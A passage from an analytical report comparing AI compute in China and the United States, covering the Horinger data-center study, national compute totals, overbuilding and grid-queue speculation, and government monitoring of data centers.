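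No Chinese site is nearly as large as the largest American ones. Amazon's New Carlisle site has the most IT power of any that Epoch AI tracks, and the next four are three American sites and one in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists five American sites as the largest planned, led by Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, at a projected 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI's power figures are estimates that fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

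### The Horinger study

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which Epoch AI published in November, is the most detailed public look at a large Chinese site. The campus has three zones, on land where officials had villages demolished. Its buildings are nearly identical three-story blocks, so it is hard to tell from their size what is inside. Cottier and Bye therefore bought high-resolution satellite images, identified the type, size and number of cooling units, and estimated IT power from the amount of heat these units could remove.

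The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips and left them out. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, which together could support 286 MW. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes two cross-checks from the longer version of the study: an estimate of 304 MW based on the site's substation and one of 230 MW based on its backup generators.

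Cottier and Bye judged which buildings were running by looking for water vapor above the cooling towers and for the colored "ghosts" that turning fan blades leave in satellite images. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation.

Satellite images don't show chips, so this part of the estimate is indirect. Cottier and Bye took Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's chip sales over time, assumed four months between sale and installation, and worked out which chips were available when each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Judging by Huawei's own disclosures, a 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100. The total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

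Horinger has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, with an interval of 3% to 13% if the Colossus 2 figure is exact. The Colossus 2 figure is more reliable than the Horinger one because it is based on a stock-market filing that lists about 440,000 chips. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those chips total 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

The four buildings can support 286 MW, but Epoch AI's site record counts only 216 MW once all four are open, because Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use. That percentage is a reported average for the whole Horinger New Area, which also has ordinary data centers. If Huawei has filled every rack in its AI buildings, the three now running would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger would then have about 10% of Colossus 2's compute instead of 7%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

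Horinger is also a fair example of China's largest sites. Cottier and Bye searched the major hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it, Huawei's Wuhu campus and VNET's in Ulanqab. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about 8% of what it projects for Colossus 2 a year earlier. It assumes Horinger's next building will hold about 76,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips, each worth roughly half an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. The building would raise the site's power by more than 60% but its compute by only about 36%.

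DeepSeek reportedly intends to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). By the same arithmetic, 160,000 chips would amount to about 78,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Horinger has now. They would need less than a third of the gigawatt that DeepSeek is reportedly planning.

### Comparing national totals

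To convert China's official total of 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026, start with the speed of one H100, which is about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit format, half its 8-bit rate. If the total is in 16-bit format:

2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.2 million H100-equivalents

If it is in 8-bit format, the answer is 1.1 million. CGTN's label for the March total suggests the larger figure but doesn't show whether the arithmetic is "dense". Chipmakers often advertise a "sparse" rating, which is twice as high because it assumes the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation. If officials added up sparse 16-bit ratings, the answer would again be about 1.1 million.

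Outside estimates support the larger number. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western clouds in April 2026, and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk article started from demand and reached 2.8 million, but the agreement is weak evidence because the second figure depends heavily on an assumed utilization rate. The article could account for only about 558,000 chips and multiplied that by five, assuming that a fifth of the fleet is in use at any moment. Assuming 30% instead would give less than 1.9 million.

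The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, estimates the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, ServerNews reports. That leaves about 3.6 million inside China, well above the official total. Some of the difference may be chips that companies own but have not installed, or smuggled chips that nobody reports to the ministry. The official total may be a fair count of installed compute, but it can't serve as a count of every chip in the country.

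Most of these chips must be Nvidia chips, older Huawei models or other Chinese designs rather than Huawei's best, the Ascend 910C. SemiAnalysis puts a system of 384 910Cs at 300 petaflops of dense 16-bit computing, or about 0.78 petaflops per chip. Cottier and Bye cite sales of 907,000 of these chips by the end of March 2026. If all of them had been running in June, they would have supplied about 710 EFLOPS, or a third of the official total.

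The United States has no comparable official total, but Epoch AI's site data give a minimum. The five sites with the most compute in that data, all American, hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, twice China's official total. Pilz and colleagues found five times as much capacity in the United States as in China. Applied to the 2.2 million to 3.6 million H100-equivalents now in China, that ratio gives a rough estimate of 11 million to 18 million for the United States. Power data give a similar estimate. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, would hold about 12 million if they had New Carlisle's ratio of compute to power. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead at about 16 to 1, but that figure covers only the compute used for training.

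China's total rose by 177% in the year to June 2026, a rate that doubles it about every eight months. The increase was about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 alone added 1.1 million in the same period.

China aims to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, or 9.9 million H100-equivalents in 16-bit format. This target is modest, since it requires growth of about 40% a year, and at last year's rate China would reach it around the end of 2027. Either officials expect a sharp slowdown or they chose a number they were sure to reach. Taipei Times (2026) reports that data-center capacity of all kinds should nearly double within five years. AI compute would have to more than quadruple in roughly the same period, so much of the increase has to come from better chips or from using a larger share of data centers for AI.

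### The spending gap

Goldman Sachs figures cited in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) put 2026 spending on AI infrastructure at about $764 billion for Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle combined, and about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The ratio is 7.5 to 1, close to the 8 to 1 that Ma cites. Chinese and American spending are growing at about the same rate, so the ratio is unlikely to fall soon.

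The comparison leaves out China's state telecom operators. Even if the reported 2 trillion yuan draft became policy and all of it were new money, it would add about $60 billion a year, and the ratio would still be near five to one. China Daily reports that China will invest 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) in information infrastructure of all kinds by the end of 2030. The five American companies plan to spend more than that in 2026 alone, though some of their money goes to sites abroad.

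A megawatt of Huawei chips does only about 40% of the computing that a megawatt does at Colossus 2, and low construction costs make up for only part of that gap. Land, buildings and utility works account for less than a third of the cost of an American AI site, so building them at a fifth of the price, as Envision does, would save about a quarter of the total. Unless Chinese servers are also far cheaper per megawatt, each unit of compute still costs more in Inner Mongolia.

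### How much of the gap comes from siting

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, with 5.6 times as much IT power and 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt. The difference per megawatt comes from the chips, and better chips would also let Huawei fill the space it already has. If all four finished buildings at Horinger were full and had Colossus 2's compute per megawatt, they would hold about 336,000 H100-equivalents. That is four times the present total, and it would raise Horinger from 7% of Colossus 2's compute to 30%. Nvidia's racks might need different cooling, but the campus would need no more land or power.

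Siting could explain at most the remaining gap at this campus, a factor of about 3.3, and it probably explains much less. Crews started clearing all three zones in 2023, but in August 2026 Huawei had only one new AI building under construction and had not started another planned one. Inner Mongolia has about 25 GW of announced data-center projects, according to Tan and colleagues. If Huawei were short of sites, it would be unlikely to leave cleared land unused in a region with so much power available.

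Chip supply is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the total computing capacity of those Nvidia makes. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. All the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, less than two-thirds of Colossus 2's capacity.

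Chinese spending is low partly because this shortage limits how many chips companies can buy. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, too few to meet demand, and that their price had risen by about 20%. The price rise indicates that buyers were not short of money.

Money would matter more if the United States allowed large chip exports. Since January 2026, American companies have been able to apply for licenses to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip with the same peak speed as the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considered a case in which China buys three million H200s in a year, more than its own factories could match until 2028 or 2029. That would more than double China's official compute total. Each H200 draws 700 watts, or about 1.2 kilowatts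 with its share of the servers and networking, so three million would need about 3.7 GW of IT power. China Mobile alone has contracts for more than 7 GW of AI data centers. But at Epoch AI's estimate of the American cost per gigawatt, building and equipping data centers for that many chips would cost about $140 billion, more than China's four largest spenders plan to invest in all of 2026.

American companies can buy chips and raise money, but they have trouble getting power. SemiAnalysis found that Texas had approved little more than a gigawatt of data-center load in a year when developers requested tens of gigawatts every month. A faster siting system would therefore add more compute in the United States than in China, where many sites are ready before the chips arrive.

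## Overbuilding: idle capacity in China and speculative projects in the United States

Chinese local governments built data centers that then stood partly empty. Most of the excess in the United States consists of requests for grid power for projects that developers will never finish. The owner of an empty data center has already spent money on it, whereas an abandoned request wastes little besides engineers' time unless a utility has built lines for it.

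### What "idle" can mean

Reports about idle Chinese data centers mix up several measurements. The rack-up rate measures how many racks are filled, the allocation rate is the share of installed chips that customers have rented, and chip utilization is the share of the chips' time or capacity that does useful work. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, argues that useful work should be the final test, since a rented chip may still be idle.

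Suppose a data center has room for 1,000 servers and has installed 500, a rack-up rate of 50%. If those 500 are busy 30% of the time, the site does the work of 150 servers, or 15% of its planned capacity. A reporter could accurately call it 50% full, 30% utilized or 85% idle. Irene and Nick cite a case from the state-run Science and Technology Daily of an AI computing center more than 20 km outside a city in western China. Its rack-up rate was below 50%, use of the installed servers was below 30%, and it cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

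Even well-run sites fall far short of 100% on some measures of utilization. Meta reported in 2024 that its chips reached 38 to 43% of their top speed while training the largest Llama 3 model. A utilization rate of 30% is therefore alarming if it means that chips are working only 30% of the time, but fairly ordinary if it means that they run at 30% of top speed.

The most widely repeated claim is that up to 80% of China's new computing capacity is unused. MIT Technology Review (2025) published it in March and attributed it to two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. The other common figure, utilization of 20 to 30%, appeared in a July report by Reuters (2025) that relied on four unnamed sources. The Strategist later gave the same range for some western data centers, but it may be repeating the Reuters estimate rather than confirming it. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites an even lower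 figure, under 5%, from a State Information Center report, but that figure covers ordinary processors on privately held servers, not AI chips.

| Figure | Published | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% used | October 2024 | State Information Center, via The Star | Ordinary processors on privately held servers |
| Up to 80% unused | March 2025 | Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, via MIT Technology Review | Newly built capacity; measure unclear |
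| 20 to 30% used | July 2025 | Four unnamed sources, via Reuters | Mainly government-backed centers; measure unclear |
| Below 50% of racks, below 30% of server capacity | Cited July 2026, with late-2024 data | Science and Technology Daily, via Irene and Nick | One AI center in western China |
| 64% of racks | 2026 | Local authorities | Racks in operation in Ulanqab |

None of these figures measures how heavily AI chips are used across China, and the low ones mostly describe 2024 and early 2025. They are good evidence that some local governments built badly, but weak evidence about the country's total compute.

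### Why local governments built too much

A local official benefits from a data center as soon as construction begins, because the investment raises regional output. Customers come later, if at all, and by then the official may have moved to another post. Officials therefore competed for projects with subsidies, tax breaks, cheap rent and housing support. The Strategist reports that Shaanxi province, which is not a national hub, built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks for data companies in the hope of becoming one.

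A slump in the property market had also left officials looking for something new to build. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, which summarizes the MIT Technology Review investigation, companies and governments proposed more than 500 projects in 2023, and at least 150 were operating by late 2024. Science and Technology Daily counted nearly 150 operating and almost 400 planned or under construction. Reuters reviewed government procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024.

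A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments expected government bodies and state-owned firms to buy the computing power, so they built without checking what the market needed. Some developers didn't need customers because they used AI projects to qualify for cheap land, loans or subsidized electricity, and in some cases sold the electricity back to the grid at a profit.

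The centers that did look for customers often had the wrong equipment. In its November 2025 report *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology explains that training a large model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips. A center with a few hundred petaflops, roughly the capacity of a few hundred H100s, can only adapt existing models, train small ones or answer users' requests. The academy found that use varied widely between centers and said that those led by local governments or state investment platforms in particular needed to become more useful.

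Demand also fell short of what builders had expected. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, led many Chinese companies to reconsider how much hardware they needed. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from 180,000 yuan to 75,000 yuan (about $10,000), and some operators shut down because renting out part of their capacity would not have covered electricity and maintenance. The lower price was about $1.70 per chip per hour. According to SemiAnalysis data, that was roughly the hourly rate for one-year H100 rentals before prices rose in 2026, so the low Chinese price alone doesn't prove that China had overbuilt more than other countries.

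### Cancellations, limits and resale

The NDRC, China's planning agency, began a national review of data centers in early 2025. According to Reuters, the agency tightened scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 and barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. It also planned to require a minimum utilization rate and a signed agreement to buy the computing capacity, though a person familiar with the plan did not give the thresholds. The purchase agreement is a strong test because developers must find a customer before they build.

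That July, Xi Jinping publicly criticized the waste, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, according to The Strategist. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2025) calls this an unusual public admission of problems with China's growth model.

By then many projects had already been cancelled. Reuters counted 11 cancellations in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025, about six times as many per month. Since state investment rose tenfold between 2023 and 2024, more cancellations were likely even if each project was no riskier than before. Governments still invested another 12.4 billion yuan in 2025 by the time of the report, most of it in Xinjiang, which is not a national hub.

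The central government also set a utilization target of 60%, but sources describe it differently. The Strategist says that every data center must reach at least 60% utilization, and that cities where existing centers run below 50% may not add large new ones. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* describes a goal of getting at least 60% of data centers online by the end of the year. If officials measure utilization by racks, as they usually do, an operator could meet the target The Strategist describes by filling racks with cheap servers that nobody uses.

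The Chinese government is also trying to sell the spare capacity. MIIT, the industry ministry, is working with the three state telecom operators to connect data centers to a national cloud service, which would assign each job to a site with room for it. Chen Yili, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said in June 2025 that the goal was to connect public computing through common standards by 2028. Customers would request an amount of computing and wouldn't need to know which chips supplied it.

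That will be hard to achieve, because the centers use a mix of Nvidia, Huawei and other chips, and software written for one often needs changes before it runs well on another. Network delay is a smaller obstacle, because batch jobs and much background work can tolerate it. The hub program aimed for delays of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, but Reuters reports that many remote sites missed the target. The resale network is therefore most useful for jobs that can wait and can run on a small number of chips. It can't link a hundred small centers to train a frontier model efficiently.

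### Has demand absorbed the surplus?

Demand has grown sharply since those reports. Companies measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Chinese usage reached about 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026 and passed 500 trillion by June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). ByteDance's Doubao model alone handled more than 180 trillion a day in June.

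To handle the June traffic of 500 trillion tokens a day, each of the roughly 2.2 million H100-equivalents in China's official total would have to process about 2,600 tokens a second. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that its Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as an H100, each read about 9,200 tokens a second or wrote about 1,850. By this rough calculation, if models read four tokens for every one they write, the June traffic might keep about half of China's chips busy, not counting any training.

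The true share could be much lower, because smaller models need fewer chips and some of the traffic may run on computers abroad. It could also be higher, since few companies run their chips as efficiently as DeepSeek. But even half of that estimate, plus training, would use more than 20% of the fleet's capacity, so 80% of it could not be idle.

Price increases also suggest a shortage. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud announced in March that it would raise prices for some AI computing services by 5 to 34%, and that Zhipu, a model developer, raised its prices by 83% in one quarter while its traffic more than quadrupled. An analyst at the research firm IDC attributed the cloud companies' increases to short supply. Companies with many idle chips would have little reason to raise prices this much.

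However, some data centers stand empty even though good chips are scarce. Zheng told a conference in November 2026 that surplus and shortage existed at the same time. Training needs large clusters while many centers have small ones, chips sit idle outside peak hours, and places with cheap power often lack customers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) also describes high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. It uses building-level data to reject the common assumption that China's data centers are empty, and puts the country's total capacity at more than 24 GW. Published estimates of total capacity differ by a factor of 15, which is a good reason to distrust any national vacancy rate.

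The surplus of modern AI chips has therefore probably gone, but many older, smaller and more remote centers remain underused. The chip shortage described earlier may also cause some of the remaining vacancy, because a company that can't buy chips can't fill its racks, even if it has customers.

### Speculative requests and borrowed money in the United States

American overbuilding often begins with a request for power. A developer that wants one 500 MW campus has good reason to ask several utilities for 500 MW each, because it can't know which will be ready first. If it asks four, their combined forecasts show 2 GW of demand for a project that will use 500 MW. Other applicants have no customer or financing and hope to sell the site, with its place in the queue for power, to someone who has both.

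Charging for a place in the queue shows how many requests are serious. After Ohio regulators approved the long-term commitments described earlier, the utility AEP Ohio reported in 2025 that its data-center requests had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some companies that withdrew may have had real projects but could not accept the terms, so the drop is only a rough measure of speculation.

The larger financial risk comes from campuses that developers do build. Many developers borrow against future rent, and a loan can run much longer than the tenant's commitment. In October 2025 Meta put its Hyperion campus in Louisiana into a $27 billion joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture. Meta's initial lease lasts four years and can be extended. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years, it may owe the venture a capped payment for the campus's lost value,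 and investors bear any loss above the cap.

Chip suppliers also take on some of the risk. In September 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy, through April 2032, any capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. The guarantee makes it easier for CoreWeave to build before it has customers, and much of what it builds will hold Nvidia chips. If demand falls, Nvidia could both lose chip sales and have to pay for idle chips.

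So far there is little sign of idle capacity. The property firm CBRE put vacancy in the main American data-center markets at a record low of 1.6% in the first half of 2025, with about three-quarters of the space under construction already leased. More recently, UDN's *陸 AI 算力服務價格漲漲漲 阿里雲四天內漲三次* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis data showing that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose almost 40%, from about $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and a glut would normally push down the price of an old chip first. The vacancy rate is weaker evidence because a building counts as occupied once a company leases it, even if the company has not yet filled it with chips.

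### The Texas queue

Texas has the largest queue on record. By August 2026, large customers had asked to connect 474 GW to the grid run by ERCOT, more than five times the state's record demand of 91 GW, set on July 22. Data centers accounted for about 90% of the requested capacity. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 projects were seeking connections.

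Data centers account for about 427 GW of these requests, more than seven times the 56 GW that Everlyn and colleagues expect the entire United States to have by the end of 2026. Even if every data center that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027 were in Texas, building all the requested capacity at that pace would take 11 years. Most of the queue therefore can't be real demand on any useful timescale, though nobody knows which projects to remove.

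Texas had already tried to discourage weak applications with Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. HeadTopics' *Texas Enacts Senate Bill 6 to Manage AI Data Center Grid Demand* (2026) explains that the law makes data-center developers share the cost of grid upgrades and allows the state to cut their power in an emergency. It applies to new customers of 75 MW or more, which must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to withdraw. But the fee is very small compared with the cost of a gigawatt campus, and developers don't have to disclose duplicate requests in other states, such as Oklahoma. ERCOT's queue was about 226 GW in November 2025, so it more than doubled while regulators were still writing the rules to carry out the law.

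A draft of those rules would make speculation much more expensive. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a developer that withdraws would pay the utility's costs and then get back only 20% of its remaining security deposit. If $50 million remained, customers would keep $40 million. The rule would discourage weak projects from joining the queue, but it would also give those already in it a reason to stay. Legislators and companies objected to the 20% limit, and the article suggested that regulators might raise refunds to encourage more developers to leave.

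The audit that Abbott ordered in August 2026 halted new connections and the Batch Zero study. It covers each project's owners, financing, tax breaks, power, water and effects on neighbors. Projects that generate all their own power may be exempt, as may those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region.

These questions could separate funded projects from speculative ones, but the order sets no standard for passing. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* warns that regulators could approve one project and reject a similar one without either developer knowing why. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that policy watchers doubted the audit would slow the industry much.

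Abbott widened the pause in September by telling the state's environmental agency to stop approving data-center permits. By November 5 ERCOT had answers from 93% of the 465 projects in the audit. The environmental agency then resumed its reviews because ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that at least one permit soon followed, for a $24 billion SpaceX project.

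The audit's effect on the queue was still unknown in early December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that the response rate had reached 95% and ERCOT planned to finish by December 10 and present its findings on December 17. Companies will fill in a form to keep their place in the queue, so a high response rate doesn't show that they have customers. The audit also covers only about a quarter as many projects as Casper counted in August.

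The findings may have little effect, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa. She takes office in January 2027 and has promised a moratorium until legislators pass stricter laws. Funded projects would then have to wait along with speculative ones, so developers might file even more requests in other states.

### Who bears the loss

In China, the public bears much of the loss when a local project fails. The city has prepared the land and paid subsidies, a state investment fund may own part of the project, and the banks that lent to it are often state-owned. Tom's Hardware reports that industry insiders expect the government to take over struggling centers and hand them to more capable operators. A takeover could put the equipment to better use, but it would also hide the loss, and the officials who approved the project would face little accountability.

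The burden is heaviest in poor provinces. The Strategist says that Guizhou has not made a profit on its data centers despite large subsidies. It also cites the province's low rank in regional output, which is weak evidence because Guizhou was poor long before it built data centers.

Private investors in China carry more of the risk as the boom shifts to large technology companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent a combined $20 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, and each spent more cash than it brought in. Their combined spending was about six times the 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) that Reuters found in government procurement documents for all of 2024. The state-backed centers that prompted reports of a glut are therefore a small part of what China is building now.

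American losses would probably fall first on the shareholders of technology companies and developers, then on their lenders. The technology companies can absorb large losses, but a developer with a single campus and heavy debts may go bankrupt if its tenant leaves. Suppliers such as Nvidia would lose money on their guarantees. Taxpayers have less at stake, mainly the tax breaks that states and counties have granted.

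Of the groups with no say in these decisions, utility customers are the most exposed. If a utility builds a substation and power lines for a campus that never opens, regulators may let it recover the cost from its other customers. Dominion's minimum charges in Virginia, 12-year contracts in Ohio and security deposits in Texas are meant to prevent this. But a contract with a bankrupt developer is worth little, so customers are safest when the utility collects enough cash or a bank guarantee before it builds.

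### Building ahead on purpose

Empty data center space can also be a sensible investment. Power lines and buildings take years to complete and last for decades, while chips lose value quickly. A company that prepares its site early can install chips as soon as they arrive. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in 2024 that spending too little on AI was a much bigger risk for his company than spending too much.

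The argument is especially strong in China, where construction is cheap. Envision reportedly pays a fifth of the American cost of $12 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate 100 MW of empty space costs about $240 million. SemiAnalysis estimates revenue at $10 billion a year per gigawatt, so the same space would earn $1 billion a year once full, or about $400 million if Huawei's weaker chips cut revenue in proportion to their computing power. Even at the lower figure, a company that expects chips soon could lose more revenue by finishing a building eight months late than it spent on the building.

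This helps explain why Huawei cleared land at Horinger well before it could fill the site, and why grid companies extend lines to the hubs ahead of demand. It doesn't justify the local centers that bought chips early and then left them idle, because the chips lost value faster than anything else in the centers. It also doesn't justify putting up a building where there are no customers and no good fiber connection.

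Beijing seems to accept the difference, since it is still expanding the national network while restricting small local projects. Writing a rule that separates the two is harder. A developer who must sign up a buyer before building is less likely to end up with an empty data center, but will also have less space ready if Chinese chip production rises or the United States allows more chip exports.

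## What each government knows about the compute on its own soil

To judge whether an empty data center is wasteful, an official has to know what is inside it and who has agreed to use it. Any AI rule that relies on compute requires similar information about where a site is, how much power it has, which chips it holds, who uses them, and for what. These facts get harder to establish in roughly that order. A large campus is difficult to hide, and its electricity usually runs through a meter. But counting the chips requires access to the building or honest paperwork. Usually only the operator's records show who the customers are, and even the operator may not know what they are computing.

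In the table below, "known" means that public documents show a national agency collects the information for most large sites. "Partly known" means that the information exists only for some sites, or that local authorities and utilities hold it. "Not established" means that there is no public evidence that the government has it. Either government may know more from intelligence work or private conversations.

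| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the site? | Known: data centers above 250 kW have to register | Partly known: local governments and utilities know their own sites |
| How much power does it have? | Known: companies register their racks, and officials inspect energy use at larger sites | Partly known: utilities and grid operators have the figures |
| Which chips does it hold? | Partly known: companies had to report chip counts in 2025 | Not established, apart from what companies disclose |
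| Who uses them? | Partly known: at least one city collects the names of customers who rent compute | Not established: owners and cloud companies know |
| For what? | Not established nationally | Not established |

### China's surveys

China tracks the compute on its soil through surveys, which cover most data centers but soon go out of date, and through live monitoring, which appears to cover fewer of them.

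Chinese companies learn about national surveys of computing resources from their local government. In January 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization issued *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), a notice for a survey by the industry ministry, MIIT. Every data center with more than 100 standard racks had to register on a national website and update its figures within a week. At 2.5 kilowatts a rack, the threshold is 250 kW, enough for about 200 H100s with their share of the servers and networking. Any cluster small enough to be exempt is too small to train a frontier model.

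Three months later, the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration (NDA), an agency founded in 2023, ordered a more detailed survey, a national compute census. The Shanghai commission passed the order on to telecom operators, data-center companies and cloud companies. They had to report on sites they had built, were building or planned to build in the city as of March 31, 2025. The topics included investment, computing capacity, the number of chips and the share made in China, the rack-up rate and the share of green power. Companies had five days to deliver two stamped paper copies and a USB drive.

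Beijing can evidently get answers from a whole industry quickly. But the notice's list of topics does not include customers or what they use the chips for. The first survey also probably didn't give the three agencies all the information they wanted, since they ordered a second so soon.

Even so, the surveys improve on how China used to calculate its national total. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute, calculated 135 exaflops for the whole country. It estimated the general-purpose part from servers alone, leaving out personal computers and phones. A register of individual sites gives officials an address and a company to check with when a number looks wrong.

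Energy inspections provide a partial check on what companies report. Under *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), the Shanghai commission inspects computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, or 2 MW, to see whether they stay within energy limits. The previous year's notice, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2025年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2025), describes a mix of paper reviews and site visits. Inspectors who visit a site can confirm that it exists and see how much electricity it uses. But they are there to check energy efficiency, and neither notice mentions counting chips.

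### Two monitoring platforms

China has at least two national platforms for live monitoring, and reports often treat them as one. The NDA's platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025 and could schedule work on 110,000 petaflops of compute, according to Global Times (2026). Scheduling means assigning work to a site that has room for it. China's total AI compute at the time was 1.59 million petaflops, so the platform could direct about 7% of it. If the 110,000 petaflops are measured at 16-bit precision, they equal the compute of about 111,000 H100s, or a tenth of the compute at Colossus 2.

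The 7% measures control and doesn't show how much the government can see. A platform can receive data from a site without being able to send it work, so the 1,129 monitored facilities may hold far more than 7% of China's compute. They probably don't hold all of it. China had 13.73 million standard racks in operation at the end of 2025. If the monitored facilities contained every one, they would average about 12,000 racks, or 30 MW, each. That would be very high in a country where registration starts at 250 kW.

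At a conference on September 13, 2026, China's industry ministry, MIIT, announced that its China Computing Power Platform had achieved integrated monitoring of compute nationwide. Xinhua reported that the platform had connected the platforms of 31 provincial-level regions and collected billions of monitoring records. Xinhua also listed the problems the system was meant to solve, including an unclear count of the country's computing resources and monitoring that lagged behind events.

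The claim is hard to accept as stated. A week later, Xinhua described the platform as still "steadily connecting" the 31 regions. In October, however, the agency repeated that nationwide monitoring had been achieved (Xiong, 2026, *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities*). CCTV News (2026) noted in its report on the announcement that MIIT's own five-year plan for the sector calls for deeper automated monitoring, so officials evidently don't regard the work as finished.

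A provincial computing platform can be linked to the national one while some of the province's data centers have yet to sign up. Shanghai's platform was among the first ten to join the national platform, in August 2025, according to *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025). Yet in 2026 the city's data bureau and communications regulator were still recruiting a first group of partners for their local platforms. Their notice, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), allowed companies with compute to offer to apply until June 15 and required those that joined to connect their systems and report the type and amount of their compute.

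MIIT has most likely built the links between governments and is still adding the data centers. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, says the system makes it possible to establish the national count, which does not mean that anyone has completed it.

### What one city collects every day

Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province, offers the clearest public view of what live monitoring can involve. Its technical specification, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), sets out the data that computing centers must send to the city's scheduling platform each day:

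- an ID for every AI chip, with its brand, model, speed and server
- the name, official registration number and industry of every company that rents compute
- the amount each customer rents, split between Chinese and Nvidia chips
- hourly figures for how heavily each customer uses the chips, memory, storage and network

A separate part of the specification covers contracts and includes a list of application codes. With complete returns, the city would know which chips each center holds and who rents them, and the application codes would give it some idea of how the chips are used. A code might show that a customer is training a model, for example, but not how capable the model is. The daily data include neither a site's address nor its electricity use, so the city would have to get those elsewhere.

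Xiamen's summary field for chip usage records only the allocation rate, but the hourly figures show whether the rented chips are doing anything.

However, the operator's own software produces all of these numbers. The specification requires encryption and a digital signature, which prove that the report came from the operator and wasn't changed on the way, but not that it is true. An operator could leave out a server or invent a chip ID, and the platform would accept the report unless someone compared it with the machines in the building.

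The reporting format also covers only "public" pools of compute. There is no public evidence that other cities collect as much detail as Xiamen, or that Xiamen passes everything it collects on to Beijing.

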